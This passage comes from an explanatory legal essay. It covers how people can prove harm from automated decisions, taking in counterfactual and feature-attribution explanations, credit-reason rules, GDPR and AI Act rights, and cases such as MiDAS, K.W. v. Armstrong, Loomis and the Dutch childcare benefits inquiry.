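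Leaving marital status aside for now, suppose the MAD is $10,000 for income, three years for time in the job and $5,000 for debt. Nora needs 8 more points. She could get them with another $4,000 of income, at a distance of 0.4, or another two years and eight months in her job, at a distance of 0.89. Paying off her whole debt would add only 6 points. The search therefore changes her income. If λ is 0.01, it stops at $50,750, where she would score 97.5, because the penalty for missing the target is still small compared with the penalty for changing the file. If λ is 1, it stops within $13 of $52,000. The lender tells Nora that it would have approved her if she had earned $52,000.

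### A true explanation without the unlawful factor

The lender's statement is correct. But Nora would also have passed, with 102 points, if the lender had not deducted 10 points because she was unmarried. Her income and her marital status were both but-for causes of the refusal, like the two drivers' mistakes in Justice Gorsuch's example of a collision. The lender has mentioned only her income, which is the lawful cause.

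A counterfactual explanation shows a person what to change, but it may not show whether an unlawful factor made the difference, which is the question in a legal claim. If a second lender used the same points for income, work and debt, ignored marital status and required 110 points, Nora would score 102 there, again 8 short, and would receive the same explanation. She could not tell from it which lender had discriminated against her.

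The program might have picked marital status instead of income, depending on how far apart it places married and unmarried people. The formula does not settle that distance, because it divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is zero when most applicants give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Someone at the lender or its software supplier has to choose a distance, or leave marital status out because advice to get married is useless.

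Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that choosing how to explain a decision gives decision makers a new kind of power. Even the scale used to compare changes in ordinary inputs, such as income and time in a job, depends on whose data the programmer uses. One lender's records might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, and a competitor's might make it $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different explanations. Developers also tend to prefer explanations that mention changes a person can make. That is sensible for advice, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it can conceal a decision that depended on race and lead people to believe they controlled the outcome.

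An explanation that includes a protected characteristic is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. They searched for the smallest change to each of five students' data that would produce an average prediction. Only the test score changed for the three white students, but both test score and race changed for the two Black students. One of the Black students, who had scored 28, would have needed to score 33.5 and be white.

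Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, while a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Nora could therefore rely on an explanation that mentioned her marital status, but the lender could not defend itself with one that omitted it. Wachter and colleagues think large statistical analyses are likely to be better than explanations of individual decisions at finding systematic bias.

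The same explanation would be strong evidence if the lender had recorded Nora's income incorrectly. Suppose she earned $53,000 and the lender recorded $48,000. Her payslips would prove the error. The lender's own statement that $52,000 would have been enough would prove that she lost the loan because of the error, without re-running the model or calling an expert. Helping people check their data for mistakes was one of the uses Wachter and colleagues intended.

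The explanation could backfire as advice. If Nora moved to a new job that paid $52,000, her time in the job would go back to zero and her score would fall to 88. Barocas and colleagues point out that counterfactuals rest on an unstated assumption that everything else stays the same. They also note a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat such an explanation as a promise, so that a lender must approve an applicant who makes the change even if the lender has since updated its model.

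### The reasons American lenders must give

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes the rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or marital status, among other grounds. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. Legislators hoped that this requirement would help consumers correct mistakes and improve their credit, and make lenders less likely to discriminate.

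Regulation B requires a lender to disclose all its principal reasons for refusing credit, and each must be a factor it actually considered. The regulation sets no fixed number, but the official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A reason can be as short as "length of employment", and the lender does not have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

A lender that uses points has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average, which can be the average for all applicants or the average for applicants who passed by a small margin. Suppose Nora's lender has these figures:

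| Factor | Nora | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96 | 110 | 98 |
| Time in job | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| Debt | −6 | −10 | −14 |
| Marital status | −10 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 92 | 111 | 101 |

Compared with all applicants, Nora is furthest behind on income (14 points), then marital status (6) and time in the job (3). Compared with those who narrowly passed, she is furthest behind on time in the job (9), then marital status (6) and income (2). Both methods are acceptable, but they give her different main reasons.

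Marital status comes second on both lists, so this lender would have to disclose it, and the notice would be strong evidence for Nora's case. According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons are closer to a justification and include what the lender held against the applicant, even if she cannot change it, while counterfactuals are closer to advice.

Few lenders would put marital status in a model so openly. If the lender instead took off points for gaps in employment, the notice would accurately list employment history as a reason. The applicant would still have to find out that this scoring disadvantaged women and then bring a disparate impact claim, for which she would need figures on other applicants.

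Job applicants often get less explanation. O'Shaughnessy mentions a 2019 Illinois law that requires companies using AI to evaluate video interviews to explain beforehand how it works and what general characteristics it assesses. Such a notice could help someone like D.K. ask for an accommodation, but she would not learn from it why the employer rejected her.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

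Analysts can't read the points for each factor off a complicated model, so they use feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to one result. Two of the best known are LIME and SHAP.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the person's file, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. Nora's lender already uses a weighted sum, so LIME would roughly recover the lender's own weights, such as 2 points per $1,000 of income. SHAP takes the difference between the person's score and an average score and divides it among the inputs. It replaces average values with the person's own, one at a time, records how much the score changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

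For Nora, whose score is 19 points below the average of 111, SHAP gives −14 for income, −6 for marital status, −3 for time in the job and +4 for debt. She missed the passing score by 8 points and would have passed if the lender had not deducted 10 points because she is unmarried. A court could easily misread the SHAP figures as showing that she would have failed anyway, since they attribute only 6 points to her marital status. The figure of 6 is correct as a comparison with the average applicant, who loses 4 points because 40 per cent of applicants are unmarried, but it does not answer the but-for question.

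Lenders have wondered whether such methods satisfy Regulation B. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces the regulation, said in a circular that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. The bureau warned in a footnote that explanations based on approximate models, which would include LIME's, may not be accurate enough. O'Shaughnessy reports that other analysts think many of these methods can comply.

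Congress put the duty to give reasons in the statute, so it binds lenders in 2026 whatever the bureau's current policy. The circular is only the bureau's interpretation. According to O'Shaughnessy, the bureau had already shifted from encouraging lenders' use of algorithms under the first Trump administration to warning about it under President Biden.

### How often explanations disagree

If two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same refusal, a court would need to know which to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method found that a bankruptcy had counted towards refusal and another found that it had counted against refusal.

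The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven facts about each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 facts about each. For a neural network trained on the defendants, they checked how each pair of methods ranked the seven facts. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, possibly because there were more facts to rank, and it was at least as bad for neural networks as for a simpler statistical model.

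In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to researchers and industry data scientists. In 68 per cent of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure does not measure how often methods disagree in general. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either chose between the explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. An expert witness in that position would struggle to show that she had applied a reliable method.

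Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found similar problems with counterfactuals. Using the same German credit data and a common type of model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. When they tried a typical applicant's counterfactuals from one model on a second model that had made the same decision, fewer than half reversed that decision. In another test, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction they shared.

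The datasets in these studies are small. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs, so it would probably be worse for a lender's model, which may have hundreds. Models simple enough to read directly, like the one that scored Nora, largely avoid the problem. Bordt and colleagues expect their criticisms to apply much less to such models, though they knew of no research testing these models in disputes.

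Bordt and colleagues mainly argue that explanations become unreliable when the two sides' interests conflict. When a hospital and a software developer examine a model together, both want the most informative explanation. But when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may sue, the bank has both the motive and the freedom to favour an explanation that suits it. A court cannot fix this by asking for the correct explanation, they argue, because a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. An outside examiner could check whether an explanation fits the model, but only by running the model on chosen inputs, and anyone who can do that can test for discrimination directly, without the explanation.

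That argument is persuasive when the examiner has access to the model, but most claimants do not have that access. An explanation can still help them because it commits the organisation to a reason. Under the three steps of *McDonnell Douglas*, a claimant can win by showing that the reason an employer gave was a pretext. If a lender says it refused someone mainly because they had been in their job for a short time, and its records show that it approved similar people who had been in theirs for less, the explanation becomes evidence against the lender. An explanation may also contradict what the organisation did, as happened to an Austrian phone customer.

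### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. Her case led to the main European ruling on explanations, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

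CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, and generally gives the person a right to contest those it allows. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars had argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to one.

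The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the information. The company went to court, arguing that the law protected its trade secrets. The company had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough, and the ruling became final. But when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying that the company had already complied. The company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

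She sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The Vienna court had noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK showed very good credit, even though the phone company had refused her as a bad risk. The court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

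In December 2023, the CJEU held in a German case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid its duties merely by pointing out that its client made the final choice.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in CK's case that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them works and of its result. Even if its system is complex, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. A formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because she could not easily understand it. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the score it had sent CK, it had to explain the difference.

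The CJEU also suggested an approach close to the one Wachter and colleagues had proposed. It said that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This approach is optional, and its weakness is that a lender could use it to tell Nora only about her income. The duty to make clear which data the organisation used is more helpful to her, because it should at least reveal that the lender considered marital status, though not that it deducted 10 points.

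The CJEU held that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge could therefore examine a formula that the claimant never sees. The CJEU also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

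### National rulings since 2025

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to draw attention to it. In September 2025 the authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 over automated scoring that had left a consumer without an energy contract, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). An order published by the privacy group noyb (2025), in a case about an energy contract, gave a company four weeks to disclose which personal data it had used, the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, and how much each input mattered. That goes further than telling a person how different data would have changed the result. PPC Land also reports that a court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to explain the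 factors behind one person's score of 85.96 per cent.

Austria's highest administrative court has since limited who is entitled to an explanation. In 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score, which it could use to decide whether to let customers pay by instalments or after delivery. A lower court ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring, because a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling, holding that the right to an explanation applies only if an automated decision was actually made about the person and had a legal or similarly serious effect. The lower court had made no finding on whether the company had refused the man anything.

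The ruling raises the problem of exposure again, because a customer must establish that someone made a decision about him before he can demand an explanation of it. A customer who never sees the option to pay later may not know that there was a decision. He can still use the ordinary right of access to ask for the score itself, which Austrian courts treat as personal data.

On the same day, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held in a parallel case that general economic statistics do not become a person's own data just because a credit agency uses them to calculate that person's score. PPC Land notes that the court did not decide whether an agency must disclose those statistics as part of the logic of an automated decision.

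### Article 86 of the AI Act

The draft EU AI Act that Bordt and colleagues analysed in 2022 contained no general duty to explain decisions, but Article 86 of the final Act, adopted in 2024, gives individuals a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, such as a tool for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

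Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it also covers cases where a recruiter looks at a score and then decides. It applies only where other EU law does not provide the right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. The explanation of the system's role may be the most useful part for a claimant. In the EU, someone in the position of D.K. or the applicants suing Workday could ask the employer whether AI had assessed them.

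Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covered most of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording the right keeps its original date. But Chapter III also contains the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. If that rule were postponed, an employer or bank could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027.

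## Cases in which the output could be checked against the facts

Re-runs, comparators and explanations help a court work out what a model would otherwise have done. A claimant can often do without them when the output concerns a fact, such as a debt, that he can check against his own records.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide who had obtained benefits by fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that MiDAS looked for discrepancies in people's records, sent them questionnaires, decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected the money by taking tax refunds and wages. It used logic trees, which are chains of fixed rules that the agency had programmed, rather than a formula estimated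 from data. According to Justia's summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), MiDAS found fraud when people failed to return the questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, that he had deliberately misled it, and that he owed $19,910. He appealed online, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. When it finally reviewed the information he had sent, it concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits and had concealed nothing. It declared its findings void in September 2015 and returned his money. Bauserman's own records were enough to show the error without the logic trees, once someone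 at the agency read them.

An initial state review found an error rate of 93 per cent (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that this rate applied to findings that no human had reviewed. Anyone with such a finding therefore had about a 93 per cent chance of being innocent, which easily meets the civil standard of proof. But refunding everybody would also have paid the 7 per cent whom the system had accused correctly. The agency could avoid this by checking each file. By the time of a settlement in early 2017, it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false, and it was still reviewing others. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

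Bauserman and others also sued for damages, because the agency had taken their money without proper notice or a hearing. The but-for question arises in such claims too, because the US Supreme Court held in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) that a person denied a hearing can recover only a token sum if a proper hearing would have reached the same result. Someone whose records prove his innocence can show that the result would have been different.

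In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for this violation of Michigan's constitution. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused of*, 2024). Michigan Public (2022) reported that only people whose money the state first took after a cut-off date would qualify. The court had ruled in 2019 that claimants had to sue within six months of the state first taking their money, so people whose money it took early had probably lost their claims.

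A parallel federal suit against two of the agency's supervisors failed. The trial court refused to let it proceed as a class action, and in June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled against the last four plaintiffs. MiDAS had targeted them, but a false finding alone did not entitle them to damages. The agency had offered them several procedures before taking any benefits, and they could not show that those procedures violated clearly established law.

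### Idaho's care budgets

A person's need for care is less clear-cut than a debt. Idaho sets a yearly care budget for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. An assessor visits each person, fills in a form of about six pages, and enters the answers into software that adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one participant, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

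In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but no reason for the cut, according to a summary of the case by Midpage, a legal research service. Participants sued, and a federal judge, Lynn Winmill, restored the old budgets while the case continued, without requiring anyone to prove that their new budget was wrong.

The participants' lawyers then questioned state officials under oath about the formula. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described what they learned in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The state had begun with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about one in five of the original number, and one region had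 too few records. The state had not updated the formula every year, although it knew it should, and had never counted how many people received too little.

Officials estimated that the formula gave between 10 and 15 per cent of participants an inadequate budget. The state answered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, and Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics". But the officials' estimate could not prove an individual claim, because it implied at most a 15 per cent chance that any one participant had too little. The human reviews that the state had abolished were better evidence. Reviewers had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure cannot describe all participants, since people with plainly inadequate budgets were presumably the most likely to ask for a review, but reviewers made each increase after looking at one person's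 needs.

Participants could still appeal, but they had to meet a "health and safety" standard that the state had never defined. The state did not tell them why it had turned them down, and they could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing. The assessor scored abilities such as eating and dressing over 13 pages, then copied the points onto a worksheet and added them up by hand. An error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at the questions and answers but not copy them, because the booklet's publisher feared losing sales. Winmill held that barring the booklet from hearings was unconstitutional, because nobody could prove an error in a document that the hearing officer could not see. A court order limiting who could read it would protect the publisher.

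He also held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He ordered the state to submit four plans within 90 days for letting participants use the booklet, finding each of them a competent helper, defining "health and safety", and improving and regularly testing the formula. Under a partial settlement, participants won the right to inspect and copy the state's budget-setting methods and data.

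The individual claims depended on whether a plaintiff's cut created a serious risk of ending up in an institution, and Winmill did not decide that for any plaintiff. The answer depended on each person's disability and on what other services could replace the lost ones. The ACLU of Idaho says that the state has not yet introduced a fair replacement for the formula, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

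### UnitedHealth's predictions

The families of two patients who had died made a similar complaint about medical need when they sued UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. Both patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of federal health insurance for older Americans. The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool said to predict how long patients need care after leaving hospital, to override doctors and stop paying for care too early.

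A court could check such a prediction against a patient's medical records. But in 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced several of the families' claims. He let them continue only with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its implied duty of good faith. The insurer's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would decide their insurance claims, so the remaining dispute is about who made those decisions. An Optum spokesperson has said that the tool does not make coverage determinations (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial*). Optum is the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, which developed the tool.

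On 9 March 2026, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents, including those on how its nH Predict tool works, whether the company meant it to replace doctors' judgment, how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and the work of its internal AI review board. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because the court was not persuaded that they mattered to a breach of contract claim. If an employee testifies that nobody departed from the tool's prediction, the families will not need the code to show that the prediction determined the decision.

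The order also cites a Senate report finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. If nothing else had changed, more than half of the later denials would be ones the company would not have made before, so the figure meets the doubling rule from drug cases. But comparing two periods cannot show that nothing else changed, and the extra denials were not necessarily wrong.

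In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of discovery to the named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth later got extra time to hand over tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action.

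In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from using a lawsuit to change a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The families replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. When these papers were filed, nearly three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or who had made the decisions.

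### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's teachers had no outside evidence as clear as a payslip or a medical record to compare with their ratings, so they asked to check the calculations. From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of them with a statistical model developed by SAS, a software company. The model compared the growth in the test results of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The district treated a result of −2 or lower as ineffective.

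Suppose a teacher's students fall 3 points short of the average. If the standard error is 1.4, the teacher scores −2.14 and is rated ineffective, but if it is 1.6, the teacher scores −1.88 and is not. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of its ineffective teachers.

The district gave teachers a list of the students linked to them and a general description of the method. SAS kept its program secret, even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores.

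In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, using its own method and the right data, from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. He thought the teachers had a strong claim on the first question, because a public employer must give enough detail for an employee to show any error in the reasons for dismissal. He relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. A court overturned the dismissals because the controllers could not have the samples tested themselves, even though they had been able to question the laboratory's director.

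Checking a teacher's score was harder than retesting a urine sample, because each score depended on the results of other teachers' students. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to recalculate them all, which might change other teachers' scores. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind every score to verify one. Smith said that the district could not deny its employees a fair hearing because of SAS's trade secrets. The remedy was for the district to stop using the scores for such decisions, which let SAS keep its secrets.

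Smith refused the district's request to reject this claim without a trial, but did not make a final ruling on whether the district had violated the Constitution. The teachers had not proved that any score was wrong. Because they were asking for an order against the policy, they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs. The case settled later that year. According to the AFT, the teachers' national union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

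### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

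No fact available at the sentencing could show that the score was wrong, because the score concerned what Loomis might do after his release. Even his later conduct would prove little, because if 70 per cent of people with his score reoffend, a man who never does may be one of the other 30 per cent. According to its own guide, the program predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision could score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

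Loomis could see part of what went into the score. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, but the developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that he could have corrected any wrong answer and could have argued that other facts made the score misleading. That would help a defendant whose file contained somebody else's arrest, but it was little use to Loomis, who objected to what the program did with the answers.

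The court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Reports must now include warnings to judges that the scores identify high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual", that the weights are secret, and that some studies have questioned how the scores treat minorities.

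Loomis also had trouble proving that the score changed his sentence. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. A judge asked to reconsider his own sentence has an obvious reason to say so, and nobody can re-run his decision to check. But Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

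The ruling is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Warren McCleskey. He could not use statistics from other people's trials to show why his own jury sentenced him to death, but Wisconsin's judges could use statistics from other people's crimes as one reason to think Loomis was dangerous. The courts answered different legal questions, though in both cases the prisoner bore the risk that the group figures did not fit him.

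### Proving an error and proving bias

Claimants in Idaho, Houston and Wisconsin also argued unsuccessfully that the formula or score treated a class of people unfairly. Winmill dismissed the claim that Idaho's budget limits openly discriminated against people with developmental disabilities. The Houston teachers said that their scores were biased by the type and size of the classes they taught. Smith answered that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" if they have some rational link to a legitimate aim. Loomis objected that COMPAS used his sex, and the parties disagreed about how it did so. The Wisconsin court accepted that using sex made the scores more accurate and found no proof that the judge had relied on his sex.

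A claimant needs only one contradicting document to prove that an input was wrong, and few organisations will defend the mistake once they see it. Bias is harder to prove because she usually has to learn how a rule treats many people and then defeat a justification for it. The most useful disclosure for one person was therefore often the list of facts about that person, such as Idaho's scoring booklet or Loomis's 21 answers. Information about how Idaho had built its formula did more for the participants as a group, because it persuaded the judge that the results were unreliable. In Houston, even access to code was not enough without everyone's data.

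The legal claims available also depend on the defendant. The constitutional right to a fair procedure binds governments, so the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth have to rely on their contracts. In Europe, CK could rely on privacy law against Dun & Bradstreet, whose favourable score contradicted the phone company's refusal.

These cases cannot show how often automated decisions are wrong, because published cases are a selected sample. People usually sue when they have noticed a mistake and found a lawyer, and the interim bill for the lawyers of Idaho's participants came to about $400,000. People who pay without suing rarely appear in court records, and neither do people whom a model treated correctly. Rejected job applicants may be missing because few of them have a document that could contradict a ranking.

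Checking a model's output against the facts may not settle a person's most serious complaint. Dutch parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud could use their documents to show that they had been entitled to the money, but the documents could not show that officials had picked their files because of their origin.

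## Presumptions and partial compensation when individual proof is missing

Several dozen of those Dutch parents complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination claims. Under EU law, a person who complains of discrimination need only establish facts from which a court may presume it, so the parents did not have to prove that an official had picked their file because of their origin. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

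### How the burden shifts in EU law

The rule comes from a 1989 CJEU judgment about pay at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. A trade union compared 157 workers and found that the men earned on average 6.85 per cent more than the women. Workers knew what they earned but not how the company had calculated it, so no woman could show that her own supplement was too small because of her sex. The CJEU held that if a pay system is totally opaque, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory.

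Opacity usually hurts the claimant, but in *Danfoss* it hurt the employer, which could end the uncertainty by explaining its pay supplements. EU directives now apply the same shift in the burden of proof to discrimination by sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, and to some kinds of discrimination elsewhere. A newer directive on pay transparency, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, goes further. An employer that has not given workers the pay information it owes them must generally disprove pay discrimination even if the worker has no statistics.

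In cases that aren't about pay, claimants still have to find the first facts themselves. University College Dublin rejected Patrick Kelly, a teacher, when he applied for a master's course in social work. He believed it had admitted women with weaker qualifications, and he asked for the other applicants' papers and scores. The CJEU held in 2011 that the rule on the burden of proof gave him no right to see them, although national courts should not let a refusal to disclose defeat the purpose of the law.

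Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia in 1961, applied twice for the same kind of job at a German company and got no interview either time. The company would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. In 2012 the CJEU held that she had no right to know, but that a court could treat a complete refusal of information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination, along with the company's failure to dispute that she was qualified. Meister still lost in the German courts in 2013. An employer's silence about its software would probably count against it in the same way but not be enough to shift the burden of proof.

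A claimant does not always need figures about the employer. In a 2019 case about fixed-term contracts at a Vienna university, the CJEU held that a worker who could not easily get the most relevant statistics could rely on general figures for the labour market.

### The childcare benefit complaints

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and for years it reclaimed large sums over small mistakes. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned soon afterwards. The inquiry did not settle whether the office had treated everyone equally harshly, but other investigators had found signs of unequal treatment. For instance, the algorithm that the office used to pick applications for manual checking gave higher risk scores to people who had only a foreign nationality.

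The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) decided to test the whole system before it ruled on any complaint. It asked for the records of everyone who had received the allowance in 2014 (527,838 people) and in 2018 (664,036). According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the first set of data took about five months to arrive. The Institute counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989. It published the results in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022).

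The table gives the shares of each group affected in 2014. The last column applies the lower limit on the probability of causation used for drug studies, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike.

| Measure, 2014 | Dutch origin | Foreign origin | Minimum probability for one affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the risk algorithm | 0.33% | 2.69% | 88% |
| Selected by a "high benefit, high risk" rule | 0.48% | 2.63% | 82% |
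| Investigated by a special fraud team | 0.07% | 1.05% | 93% |
| Checked before the final award | 10.37% | 16.56% | 37% |
| Any of these four | 11.03% | 21.38% | 48% |
| Labelled "intent or gross negligence" | 0.48% | 3.25% | 85% |
| Entered on a fraud blacklist | 1.59% | 7.82% | 80% |

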